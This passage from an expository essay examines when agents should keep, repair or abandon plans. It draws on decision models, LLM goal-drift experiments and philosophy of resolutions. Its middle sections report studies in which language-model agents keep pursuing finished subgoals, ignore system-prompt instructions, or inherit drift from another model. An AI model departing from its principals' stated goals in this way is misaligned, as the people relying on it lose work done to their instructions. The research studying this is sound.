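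The agent can't learn this margin just by maximising its reward after penalties. The margin is a penalty for changing course, so it can only reduce that total, and the agent would do best by setting it to zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the margin separately to match the lead.

They tested the method in a game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. After 250 rounds of training they moved the target, so the routes the agent had learned were still passable but led to the wrong place. This change resembles the editor's cut more closely than anything in Tileworld does. In the next ten rounds, agents with the learned margin reached the new target 52% of the time, against 18% for a fixed margin and 15% for one that shrank the longer an option had lasted. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, and results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation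 for the fixed margin was 38 percentage points, which suggests that a couple of runs adapted almost at once and most of the others not at all.

On the four-room grid, commitment for its own sake slowed agents down. Agents with the shrinking margin followed each option for 27 steps on average and needed 69 steps to reach the goal, while agents with no margin needed 27 and those with the learned margin needed 19.

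The learned margin gives less protection against errors than a fixed one. If an error makes an alternative look better, the margin's target drops to zero just when the agent needs a margin. The agent is then protected only because it adjusts the margin gradually. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that the same delay can keep the agent on an outdated option for a while after a real change, and that the method depends on ranking the options correctly.

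### Repair, replace or abandon

Under the interruption rule, an agent either continues or chooses again. An agent with a long plan can also keep most of it and change the part that has failed. Tewari models a choice between repairing a damaged plan, replacing it and abandoning the goal.

The model measures damage by its *effective depth*, *d*, the share of the remaining actions that have failed or that depend, directly or indirectly, on a failed action. If the first of ten actions fails and three others rely on its result, the depth is 0.4. This may overstate the damage, since replacing the failed action might leave the other three unaffected.

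Suppose an agent has ten tasks left on the hospital report when one of them fails. Making a new plan takes 8 hours. Repairing the old one takes 10*d* hours and leaves a plan that is worse than a new one by the equivalent of 20*d* hours of work. Repair changes a fraction 0.5*d* of the tasks, and replanning changes 0.7 of them. Each changed task adds one hour of work for the agent's collaborators, because they had arranged their own work around it. Tewari calls this added time per changed task the *stability price*, *σ*.

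| Response | Payoff | Total cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | *V* − quality loss − repair cost − *σ* × tasks changed | 20*d* + 10*d* + 5*d* = 35*d* |
| Replace | *V* − replanning cost − *σ* × tasks changed | 8 + 7 = 15 |
| Abandon | *W* | – |

Here *V* is the value of completing the best plan now available, and *W* is the value of whatever the agent would do instead, such as handing the problem to a person. Repair is better than replacement when 35*d* is less than 15, so the threshold is *d* = 3/7, or about 0.43.

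How far a failure spreads depends on how the tasks are connected. If each of ten tasks needs the result of the one before, a failure in the first affects all ten and a failure in the last affects only itself. The average is 5.5 tasks, a depth of 0.55, which is above the threshold, so an agent that knows only that some task has failed should replace the plan. If the ten tasks are instead a booking and an interview at each of five hospitals, a failed booking affects two tasks and a failed interview affects one. The average depth is then 0.15, and the agent should repair the plan. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the decisions differ only because the tasks are connected differently.

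An agent can do better in the serial plan if it finds out which task failed. It should replace the plan after a failure in any of the first six tasks and repair it after a failure in the last four. This lowers the average time from 15 hours to 12.5, so finding out is worthwhile if it takes less than two and a half hours. With the five hospitals, finding out doesn't help, because the agent should repair the plan whichever task failed.

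Whether to abandon the goal depends on *V* and *W*. Suppose *V* is 40 hours, so that replacing the plan yields 25. If the outside option *W* is worth 20, the agent never abandons the goal. If *W* is worth 30, the agent never replaces the plan. It repairs the plan when 40 − 35*d* is more than 30, so when the depth *d* is less than 2/7, and otherwise abandons the goal.

The stability penalty can justify keeping the worse plan. At a depth of 0.4, repair takes 12 hours, counting work and lost quality, and a new plan takes 8, so an agent working alone should replace the plan. But repair changes two tasks and replacement changes seven. If each change takes other people more than 0.8 hours, the five changes avoided outweigh the four extra hours. Without the stability penalty, the depth above which the agent should replace the plan falls from 3/7 to 4/15. The penalty has this effect only if it depends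 on how much the agent changes. If the editor takes an hour to approve any revised plan, however small the revision, that hour is added to both options and doesn't affect the choice.

The repair-or-replace model comes from a single-author preprint by an investment firm, and there is little evidence yet that it describes real agents. Tewari reports about 1.6 million numerical evaluations with no violations of the claimed results. These evaluations recompute the payoffs from the model's definitions, so they check the algebra but don't test how deployed agents behave. For instance, they can't show that repair takes steadily more resources as damage increases. A language model might use about as much computation to repair one task as to repair five.

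Tewari also compares the model with published experiments, without fitting its parameters to them. In a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents by Yuan and colleagues, repair methods preserved 86% to 92% of an itinerary, while replanning preserved 57% to 65%. Replanning succeeded more often than repair only when several things went wrong at once and the strongest language model did the planning. This is consistent with Tewari's model, which predicts that replacement is best when damage is severe and new plans are reliable and take little effort to make, but other models could predict the same.

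### Keeping a plan one would not choose afresh

A plan can also get worse but still work. Suppose the hospitals change their schedules, and the agent's old plan now takes two hours longer per remaining task than a new plan would. Making the new plan and getting everyone to agree to it would take 15 hours. The agent should keep the old plan if five tasks are left, because switching would save only 10 hours on them, but replace it if ten are left, because switching would save 20.

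An agent in the first situation may know that its plan is inferior. It would choose the new plan if both were ready-made and nobody yet relied on either, but it keeps the old one because of what switching would require. Two agents with the same goal in the same circumstances can therefore be right to follow different plans, because they started with different ones. Tewari calls this *commitment hysteresis*, borrowing a term for effects that depend on a system's history.

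Bratman's reply to Davidson relied on the effort it takes to find out whether a better plan exists. This argument goes further because it applies to an agent that has already found out.

The comparison includes only future costs, so it differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. If the dataset application has spent three weeks in a queue and a different application would have to wait another three weeks, only the future wait is a reason to continue with the first application. That wait would count just as much if the first application had gone through the queue in a day.

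Tewari proves that if revising a plan were free, the agent would never do better by continuing with an outdated one. This is the planning counterpart of the interruption theorem. If every revision has some minimum cost, the agent should tolerate a range of small mismatches between plan and world. If the harm from a mismatch also grows at least as fast as the cost of repairing it, the agent should continue until the mismatch reaches a threshold and then revise. This margin is like the deliberation cost, but it would remain even if the agent's estimates were perfect and its thinking took no time, as long as other people had to adjust.

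The best margin also depends on how often the world changes. In 22 of 25 randomly chosen versions of the model, more frequent disruptions made it best to tolerate a larger mismatch. Tewari attributes this to repaired plans soon going out of date again, which reduces the benefit of prompt repair. Kinny and Georgeff found the opposite in the fastest versions of Tileworld, where cautious agents did better. The results probably differ because a Tileworld agent gains nothing by continuing once its hole has vanished, whereas Tewari's agent has a plan that still works, only less well.

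Repeated repairs can make a plan harder to work with. Tewari calls this *patch debt* and assumes that each repair adds to it until the agent makes a new plan. If the debt eventually outweighs the extra effort of replanning, an agent that keeps revising should repair its plan a limited number of times and then replace it. If the debt levels off below that point, the agent may do best to keep repairing indefinitely. The assumption fails for repairs that simplify the plan, such as combining two interviews that clash.

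The model is less useful when a subgoal loses its purpose. After the editor's cut, every step of the dataset application still works, so the depth of damage is zero and the plan needs no repair. The agent will continue unless something else makes it lower *V*, the value of finishing. If *V* drops to zero, any worthwhile alternative is better and the agent abandons the application. The model then ignores the sponsor's wasted work, because the stability price applies to changing a plan and not to giving one up. A designer who wants the agent to take the sponsor into account has to subtract a penalty for that work from *W*.

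## Language-model agents whose subgoals take over

The agents described so far keep a record of their subgoals that a program can read. Soar stores each subtask with the reasons for it, and a reinforcement learner keeps track of which option it is running. An agent built on a language model has no such record unless its designers add one. At each step, a program sends the model one long text, its *context*. This usually begins with a *system prompt* that states the main goal, followed by messages from users, everything the model has written so far, and the results of its searches and other actions. The model writes the next piece of text, and the program carries out any action specified in the text and adds both the text and the result to the context.

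A subgoal in such an agent is a sentence in the context. Suppose a language model is writing the hospital report. Early on it wrote "First I need the regional dataset", and since then it has written forty messages about forms and sponsors. When the editor's message about the cut arrives, that text is all still in the context. The model has to work out from one new message that the application is pointless, and then write something unlike the forty messages before it. This is harder because language models tend to continue the patterns in their context.

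The result can be *goal drift*, an agent's departure over time from the goal its designers or users gave it. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of their examples, an agent has to identify an actress and then find out something about her. Its first search identifies her, but it runs three more searches on the same film. In another, several agents share a task, and the one that checks answers keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough and sending the others back to revise them. Each search or rejection looks reasonable by itself, so the agent gets no obvious signal that something has gone wrong.

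### An experiment with a finished subgoal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models return to their main goal after completing a subgoal. The models managed a simulated investment fund, and their main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. First, they had to maximise profits until the fund had $5 billion under management, which would let it make larger environmental investments. The system prompt instructed them to sell high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones as soon as the fund reached that sum. They received no notice when this happened, so they had to keep checking the fund's size with a tool.

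The prompt therefore contained an explicit override rule. The agent only had to look up a number and act on it, without judging whether making profits still served the main goal.

Arike and colleagues fixed in advance when the fund would reach $5 billion, so that the subgoal lasted between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, and then scored the next ten quarters. By the time of the switch, more than 95% of the portfolio was in profitable, high-emission stocks. They used two scores, each running from 0 to 1:

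- *Drift through action* compares the agent's purchases with those in a baseline run that had no subgoal. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% after the subgoal, the score is 0.2.
- *Drift through inaction* is the extra share of the final portfolio that is still in high-emission stocks, again compared with the baseline. It rises when the agent fails to sell.

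The four models differed widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a subgoal of 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. But each model's 20 runs at a given length continued from the same history, so one unusual history could have affected all 20.

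Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks when nobody pressed it to do otherwise, but it kept more of the old ones the longer the subgoal had lasted. The report writer would make the same mistake if it worked on the remaining chapters but left the dataset application open.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first tested whether the system prompt had ended up too far back in the context. They replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and drift mostly fell to low levels, so distance alone doesn't explain it. Next they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern could no longer trade. Agents drifted more as the number of random replies in the context grew, and the models that had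 drifted most before tended to do so again. This suggests that agents drift because they imitate their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Imitation would also explain a difference between two of the tests. In the simpler one, the agent had a single goal throughout but received emails and news articles urging it to pursue another. A firmer system prompt, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore everything else, greatly reduced drift in that test but was not enough in the test with a subgoal. An agent under pressure can stay on course by repeating its first answers, but if it repeats them after finishing a subgoal, it keeps pursuing that subgoal.

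### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar tests on newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. Pressure from emails and news no longer had much effect, and every newer model kept to its goal for 30 quarters apart from minor fluctuations. They then had these models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. A model that takes over a long task from another could be in the same position.

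They also repeated the test with a subgoal, this time with profit as the main goal. The agent first had to bring the fund's emissions below a set level and then switch to the most profitable stocks. In one version, GPT-4o-mini worked through the subgoal and ten more quarters before a newer model took over. The table shows the results for a subgoal of 32 quarters and for a test in which the researchers reversed the agent's goal halfway.

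| Model | Continues a run that drifted under pressure | Finishes its own subgoal and switches | Takes over after GPT-4o-mini's subgoal | Adopts a reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Low drift | Recovers | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Low drift | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Recovers partly | Low drift | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopts the drift | Low drift | Not consistently | Yes |
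| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Recovers partly | Drifts | Not consistently | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Adopts some drift | Drifts | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Drifts | Not consistently | No |

Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift in all of these tests, which don't cover any model released since. The "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, generally did better than the standard versions.

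Most of the models that failed to recover correctly identified which goal applied. They put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B states that profit is now its sole objective and calls two holdings left over from the subgoal "prime candidates for sale". It then keeps them because it has "no explicit sell orders", although the system prompt contained an instruction to put its entire budget, including earlier investments, into the right stocks.

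Drift was higher after 32 quarters than after 16, and Menon and colleagues suggest that the length of the context may matter. The build-up of wrong stocks over a longer period would have a similar effect. Counting the ten quarters after the switch, GPT-4o-mini has bought the wrong stocks for 42 quarters in the long version and 26 in the short one. If the fund invests the same sum every quarter, the stocks hold their value, and its successor buys the right stocks for ten quarters without selling any, the wrong stocks still make up 81% of the portfolio in the long version and 72% in the short one.

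In the reversal test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, replacing the profit goal with a low-emissions goal, and sent no message announcing the change. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that its holdings were the opposite of what the new goal required and began selling them, while the standard version kept ranking stocks by growth.

A model that generally puts the system prompt above other messages can still be prone to drift. Qwen3-235B prioritized the system prompt more reliably than any model except the two GPT-5 ones, yet it was among the most prone to drift.

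Recovery also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, so an agent that treated the sickest first counted as drifting. A model might do that because it had lost track of its instructions or because its training favours helping the sickest, and the drift score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

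The tests with a subgoal measure whether an agent drops a finished subgoal, and show less about whether it keeps one that is still useful. Arike and colleagues didn't score the first phase, and reran it if the agent hadn't followed the subgoal closely enough. Menon and colleagues observed the first phase and found frequent lapses there, as well as after the switch.

### Keeping the plan in code

If agents drift because their commitments exist only as text, a designer could store the commitments somewhere else. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system in which a conventional program, called the Executive, keeps all beliefs, goals and plans. The language model can only submit proposals in a fixed format. For instance, it might propose the rule that clicking on one object moves another, and predict the result of trying it. The Executive records the prediction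 before the agent acts and accepts the rule only if the result matches. It also compiles a plan, which the agent consults at each step, whatever else is in the context.

Arjmandi tested the system on games from ARC-AGI-3, a collection in which players have to discover the rules. When the plan was stored, the agent abandoned it on none of the scored steps, for an abandonment score of 0.00. When Arjmandi removed only the store, the score rose to 1.00. Each condition had only three runs of a single game. One run without the store produced nothing to compare the agent's actions with, so the score of 1.00 comes from two runs, although a single run could contain up to 394 scored steps.

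The agents without the store were scored against a plan they never saw. The program worked out which plan the full system would have adopted and counted how often the agent departed from it. An agent would be expected to depart from a plan it can't see, so the experiment shows that the stored plan controlled what the agent did, but not that a model forgets a plan it has in its context.

Following the plan didn't help the agent win either. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, with or without the store. Arjmandi reports this prominently, and had said in advance that a result near zero would rule out any claim about performance.

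### A perfect score for keeping everything

An abandonment score of 0.00 is desirable only if the plan is worth following. Suppose the report writer's program stores "obtain the regional dataset" as the current subgoal and presents the next form at every step. This stops the agent from switching to something else, but the program will also keep presenting forms after the editor's cut. A model that relied on its context alone could at least have read the editor's message and changed course.

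A single score can hide whether an agent drops the right subgoals. Suppose two agents have the same ten subgoals, and two of those subgoals lose their purpose. The first agent keeps all ten. The second drops the two that no longer matter, but also drops one that does. If agents are scored on how much of the original plan they keep, the first gets 100% and the second gets 70%, although the first has made two mistakes and the second only one. If they are scored only on whether they drop pointless subgoals, an agent that drops everything gets 100%. Evaluators need to count both the pointless subgoals an agent keeps and the useful ones it drops.

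Arjmandi's system demotes a theory when its predictions fail, and it tested about three wrong theories in a run of 400 actions. Arjmandi reports no score for how quickly the system gave up plans that weren't working. Failed predictions also wouldn't reveal the editor's cut, because every form would still do exactly what the agent predicted.

### Sorting finished work after a change of mind

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) measures both errors in agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. The agent has to decide whether to keep, patch or discard the result of each finished step. Other benchmarks, such as InterruptBench for web agents, score whether an agent eventually adapts. Chowdhury also measures whether it reuses work that is still valid.

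In one example, an agent looking for a hotel has searched, filtered the results by location, and then filtered the remaining hotels by rating. If the user also asks it to check reviews, the results of all three steps remain valid. If the user no longer wants a fancy hotel, the agent can discard the rating filter and apply the next step to the longer list. If the user asks for a hotel near the airport instead, the location results are out of date, and so are the rating results, because they were drawn from hotels in the wrong part of town.

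A model that checks only the rating filter can miss this last consequence, because the user hasn't changed the rating requirement. Chowdhury proves that the problem is general. Suppose a step depends on an earlier one, and the user changes a requirement that the later step doesn't mention. Both results are stale if the earlier step relied on that requirement, and both are fine otherwise. A rule that considers only the later step's own requirement must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either reuse stale work in the first or throw away good work in the second.

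Chowdhury therefore has the program record which requirements and earlier results each step relied on. The language model determines only what kind of change the user's message makes. The program then follows the recorded dependencies and keeps a result only if nothing it depends on has changed. Soar records reasons in a similar way, but Chowdhury's program can also patch a result.

Chowdhury compared several policies on 1,080 cases built from CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks:

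- An agent that restarted from scratch always answered correctly but reused nothing.
- An agent that kept everything was correct in 67% of cases. It reused stale results in all 360 cases where the user had replaced a preference.
- An agent that followed the recorded dependencies, and knew what kind of change the user had made, was always correct and spent 43% less than one that restarted.
- GPT-4o, judging each step separately, never reused a stale result but achieved only 44% of the possible savings.
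- GPT-4o, classifying the change once, achieved 90% of the possible savings on 300 paraphrased requests, also without reusing anything stale. All its mistakes concerned the remark "that's more than I need", which it took for a change of preference, so it discarded work it could have kept.

On artificial tasks that Chowdhury designed to have more complicated dependencies, a single classification achieved all the possible savings with each of three models. When GPT-4o judged the steps separately, it achieved 28% of the savings and reused 30 stale results. The difference was smaller on another set of tasks, where GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the savings step by step and made one wrong reuse in 150 cases.

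In a further test that bears more directly on drift, Chowdhury had GPT-5 continue 120 tasks after a change. When it kept the finished work and the complete message history, it passed 11% of them, no more than when it restarted. It passed 52% when it kept the finished work but received a fresh context listing only what was done and what remained. The old messages may have kept drawing the model back to the old request, as Arike and colleagues' experiments would suggest. But the fresh context also listed exactly what was left to do, which may have helped just as much.

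This method handles changes like the editor's cut well. The report-writing program would keep the interviews for other chapters, patch the introduction that mentions the regional figures, and discard the half-finished application. But discarding its own record doesn't withdraw the application from the health authority, and Chowdhury excludes actions with such outside effects. The method also fails if the program hasn't recorded a dependency. To guard against this, the program can treat any step with missing records as depending on everything, but it will then redo work that was fine.

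The change also has to reach the agent as a message. Chowdhury generated the messages from templates or had them paraphrased, and each told the agent that the user wanted something different. If the statistics office publishes free regional figures without announcing them, the agent gets no message and has to notice for itself that its subgoal is no longer worth the effort.

### A second agent that steers the first

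Shen and colleagues assign this task to a second language model, the *steering agent*, which watches the first and occasionally sends it a note. Each time something happens, the steering agent takes about 0.3 seconds to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether intervening now would affect the outcome. If it decides to intervene, it takes about 30 seconds to reason at length and write a short instruction, such as which search to run next. The quick judgment serves the same purpose as the filter override in IRMA, but the steering agent learns from experience when to intervene.

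The quick judgment gives a priority *v* between 0 and 1, and the designer sets a threshold *τ*. The chance *p* that the steering agent intervenes follows from

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*v* / (1 − *v*)] / [*τ* / (1 − *τ*)].

With a threshold of 0.8, a priority of 0.6 leads to a note 27% of the time and a priority of 0.9 leads to one 69% of the time. The designer can lower the threshold to get more notes without retraining the model.

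To train the quick judgment, Shen and colleagues stop a search partway and have the steering agent write four different notes. They let the search continue twice from each note and twice without one, and average the two final scores in each case. The priority of that moment is the average absolute difference between each note's score and the score without a note. If the four notes lead to scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search scores 0.5 without a note, the priority is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.2. The two notes that lowered the score raise the priority as much as the two that improved it. The steering agent therefore learns to recognise moments when a note matters, whether or not the first agent has drifted. It learns separately which notes improve the result.

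They tested this on seven sets of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The table compares steering with two other uses of the same supervising model, both of which also involved training.

| Supervision | Average score | Searcher's turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 6.4 |
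| A plan before the search starts | 45.9 | 8.8 |
| A check of the finished answer | 44.9 | 6.8 |
| Steering during the search, about one note per task | 49.4 | 6.2 |

The searcher gained less from the advance plan than from one well-timed note, even though it kept the plan in view for the whole task and so had a kind of stored commitment. Steering added only 1.8 points without training, but 17.1 with training and the highest frequency of notes. The trained steering agent also helped three other searchers it had never worked with. It improved results on two of three harder sets of questions that required searching the open web, and the average score on the third didn't change.

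Frequent intervention can also make results much worse. Shen and colleagues had a steering agent supervise a team of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser, reviewing the work each handed on. An untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the average score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained one raised the average score by 5.3 points, but lowered scores on two sets of questions that needed only one search, where the team presumably needed little correction.

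These scores measure answer quality, not drift. A note that pulls the agent away from a useful subgoal lowers the score, and so does failing to end a useless one, so the score doesn't separate the two errors. Some of the improvement may also have come from the steering model doing part of the searcher's work rather than from reducing drift. In the main tests, the steering model was newer and more capable than the searcher, and its notes could name the exact query to run.

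The notes disappear after the searcher's next action, so an outdated note can't keep it working on a subgoal that is no longer worth pursuing. But a note also can't keep the searcher on a subgoal that takes many steps, so the steering agent has to notice each time the searcher strays.

### When a new plan is worth making

How often an agent should replan also depends on how much it can safely assume. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two strategies for agents that can see only part of their surroundings. An *aggressive* agent guesses whatever it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when an action fails. A *conservative* agent plans only as far as its observations reach, carries out that plan, and then extends it. In the terms used in the Tileworld experiments, the aggressive agent is bolder.

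In one set of tasks, the agent had to find its way to a coin through nine rooms with no information about how they were connected. Aggressive and conservative agents succeeded about equally often, but the aggressive ones made many more failed attempts and needed about as many calls to the language model. Their long plans saved hardly any calls because the plans were based on guesses and the agents soon had to replace them.

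The aggressive agents did better when Huang and colleagues gave them reliable statistics, such as that one room lay west of another 83% of the time. With these, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the reduction comes from both the extra information and the longer plans. Longer plans also reduced calls in a second set of tasks, where agents moved household objects between rooms and could rely on common sense about where things are usually kept.

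A long plan can easily fail even when it is based on good statistics. If a route depends on four independent guesses that are each right 83% of the time, all four are right only 47% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that the models still treated the statistics almost as facts. These tests used accurate statistics, so they don't show how much worse the agents would do with misleading ones.

The goal never changed in these tasks, and the agent knew its plan was wrong as soon as an action failed. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how much effort replanning takes and saves, not whether agents keep useful subgoals or drop useless ones. Their results fit Tewari's threshold for repairing or replacing a plan in one respect: a new plan helps little if the agent has nothing better to base it on.

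In one version of the experiment, the model wrote its guesses into a formal description of the rooms, and a conventional program computed the route. The description did not distinguish doors the model had seen from doors it had assumed. If the program marked each guess and recorded which subgoals depended on it, as Chowdhury's does for a user's requirements, it would be able to work out which parts of the plan to drop after finding one locked door.

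## Resolutions that must withstand temptation

In most of the examples so far, a false alarm wastes only some thinking time, because the agent can rely on its own deliberation. But if an override rule makes an agent reconsider while its preferences have temporarily shifted, it will deliberate with the shifted preferences and may drop a subgoal that it valued the day before and will value again the day after.

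### A plan that looks worse up close

Suppose a person is writing the hospital report and plans to spend tomorrow on a tedious application form. The work has a cost of 6 and brings a benefit of 8 the day after. She has a *present bias*, which means that she gives extra weight to whatever is happening now. She counts today's costs and benefits in full and halves everything later. Today the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so the plan is worth

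½ × (−6) + ½ × 8 = +1.

By tomorrow the cost is immediate, and she halves only the benefit. Carrying out the plan is then worth

−6 + ½ × 8 = −2.

The form takes as much work and will help as much as she expected. But a rule to reconsider whenever a plan's value falls will still be triggered tomorrow morning, when skipping the form (0) will seem better than doing it (−2). Putting it off for one more day will seem better still, because that plan will again be worth +1. The same thing will happen the next morning, so she could intend every day to fill in the form tomorrow and never do it.

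Caring less about the future doesn't by itself produce such reversals. If she discounted costs and benefits by 10% for each day of delay, the plan would be worth 1.08 today and 1.2 tomorrow. The weights on the cost and the benefit would grow in the same proportion each day, so the plan's value could never change sign. With present bias it can, because the weight on the cost doubles overnight while the weight on the benefit stays the same.

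In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a smoker who wants to give up soon but, whenever somebody offers her a cigarette, would rather smoke it. No single cigarette does much harm, and she can smoke this one and still give up soon. But if she acts on her strongest desire each time, she will never stop.

### Tying oneself to the mast

The economist Robert Strotz studied these reversals in the 1950s and described two ways to deal with them. One is to make only plans that one will later be willing to carry out. The writer would predict that she won't fill in the form, so she would leave it out of her plans. This avoids disappointment but gives up a plan worth +1. Philosophers call this approach *sophistication*, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object that the sophisticated person still gives in to temptation.

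The other is precommitment. The philosopher Jon Elster later made Ulysses its standard example. The writer could promise to pay a colleague 3 tomorrow if she hasn't finished the form. Tomorrow, doing the form will be worth −2 to her and skipping it −3, so she will do it. Any penalty above 2 would be enough. She never has to pay it, so the plan is still worth +1 today.

Precommitment works just as well against good reasons to stop, because neither a penalty nor a device that forces her to act responds to why she wants to stop. Suppose she learns overnight that the form will bring a benefit of only 5. It is no longer worth the 6 it takes to do, even for somebody without a present bias. She must now either do the form, which looks to her like −6 + 2.5 = −3.5, or pay the penalty of 3. She pays, although doing the form would have left her only 1 worse off overall. If the form had become completely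 useless, the penalty would have left her 3 worse off, and being forced to do the form would have left her 6 worse off.

### Holton's resolutions

Holton thinks that people can often resist temptation without any outside device by forming a *resolution*, an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations they expect to have. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant, then fancies another and switches, is at worst fickle. Someone who resolves to work this evening because she expects to be tempted not to, and then gives in, is weak-willed.

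Philosophers have usually defined weakness of will as acting against one's judgment of what is best. Holton objects that a man may believe he should give up meat, eat it cheerfully, and never have intended to stop. He is inconsistent, but most people would call him weak-willed only if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and failed. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

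On his account, a person keeps a resolution mainly by refusing to reconsider it. Someone who fully reconsiders a resolution suspends the commitment while the question is open, and under strong temptation people rarely get it back. He compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. But a person can't avoid thinking about the resolution altogether. A smoker who wants to stop, for example, has to notice when she has picked up a cigarette. She needs *rehearsal*, which means reminding herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without asking again whether to keep it.

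Holton cites experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues offered children one cookie if they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see either reward found it much harder to wait. Many who succeeded covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and some quietly repeated that they were waiting for two cookies. Holton thinks the sight of a cookie prompts children to reconsider their resolution to wait. The results support his account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that looking at food makes children want it more.

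Refusing to reconsider can look irrational. Suppose a young smoker has good reason to give up soon, though no particular day matters. Smoking this morning's cigarette seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today, but fine if she has resolved to stop next week. The resolution seems to have created a reason out of nothing, a problem Bratman calls *bootstrapping*. Bales and Handfield (2021) accept that resolutions provide reasons. Holton instead says that the resolution gives the smoker a reason not to *reconsider*. If she reconsiders anyway, the resolution is one consideration among many and may well be outweighed.

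Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) support this distinction with the example of a captain whose ship is under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could work out the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. But he expects more attacks, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment and turns to other work. If he reconsidered at that moment, he would do the calculation and fire only one missile. Holton concludes that an agent can rationally form an intention that it would revise on reconsideration, as long as it is also rational not to reconsider. The captain saves time by not reconsidering, but the tempted smoker could reconsider in a few seconds, so her reason for not doing so has to be that she would probably reconsider badly.

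Holton allows exceptions. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and the thirst is far worse than expected, keeping the resolution is mere stubbornness. Dropping a resolution because it rested on a false belief isn't weakness of will either, unless the new belief is a rationalisation that the temptation produced.

In his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions: an intention to do something and a second-order intention that protects it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. The writer who no longer wants to fill in the form may also no longer want to be someone who sticks to her resolutions. A third intention to protect the second would have the same weakness. The objection is weaker if the protection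 is a trained habit that she follows without consulting her preferences, and Holton says that non-reconsideration must come from deeply ingrained habits. But it applies fully to any agent that can change the habit while tempted, so self-modification is a problem for resolutions as well.

### Whether one would later regret giving in

Sometimes a tempted person does reconsider. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines a diner who likes wine but wants to work after dinner, and so has a policy of drinking only one glass. When someone offers a second, the diner briefly ranks two glasses above one, just this once, and wonders whether to keep to the policy. The diner is then already reconsidering, so refusing to reconsider can no longer help.

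Bratman thinks the policy still has a presumption in its favour, provided the diner has no reason to distrust how it came about. But a present preference for something else normally outweighs that presumption. People base their policies on their preferences, and following a policy regardless of them would be "policy worship". The regret the diner expects to feel changes the balance. A planning agent normally identifies with how it will see things later, so it can discount a preference that it knows it will regret acting on.

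The *no-regret condition* in the MIT lecture notes requires that, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad to have kept the resolution and would regret having broken it. The writer's form meets both requirements. The day after tomorrow, she will be glad if she did the work, because she will have a benefit of 8 for a cost of 6, and if she didn't, she will have saved the 6 but wish she had the 8.

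Bratman's second argument, which doesn't depend on regret, is that a general policy has a stronger claim than the preference for a second glass to represent where a person really stands. The policy organises the person's thoughts and actions over months or years, while the preference concerns only one choice. This argument fits the diner well, but the writer's plan for a single form organises much less of her life, so she has to rely more on the argument from regret.

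The later self can also be wrong. Suppose someone has resolved to join a strict sect and has doubts on the way there. If she goes, the sect will teach her to be glad she joined, so at the end of the plan she will be glad she ignored her doubts, even if they were well founded. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Hinchman presents his own counterexample to Bratman's condition and argues that commitment depends on whether the agent can trust itself. Holton treats regret as a *sign* that a choice was mistaken, not as what makes it mistaken. On that reading, the sect member's gladness is weak evidence that she chose well, because the sect would have produced it whether or not she did.

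### Drinking the toxin

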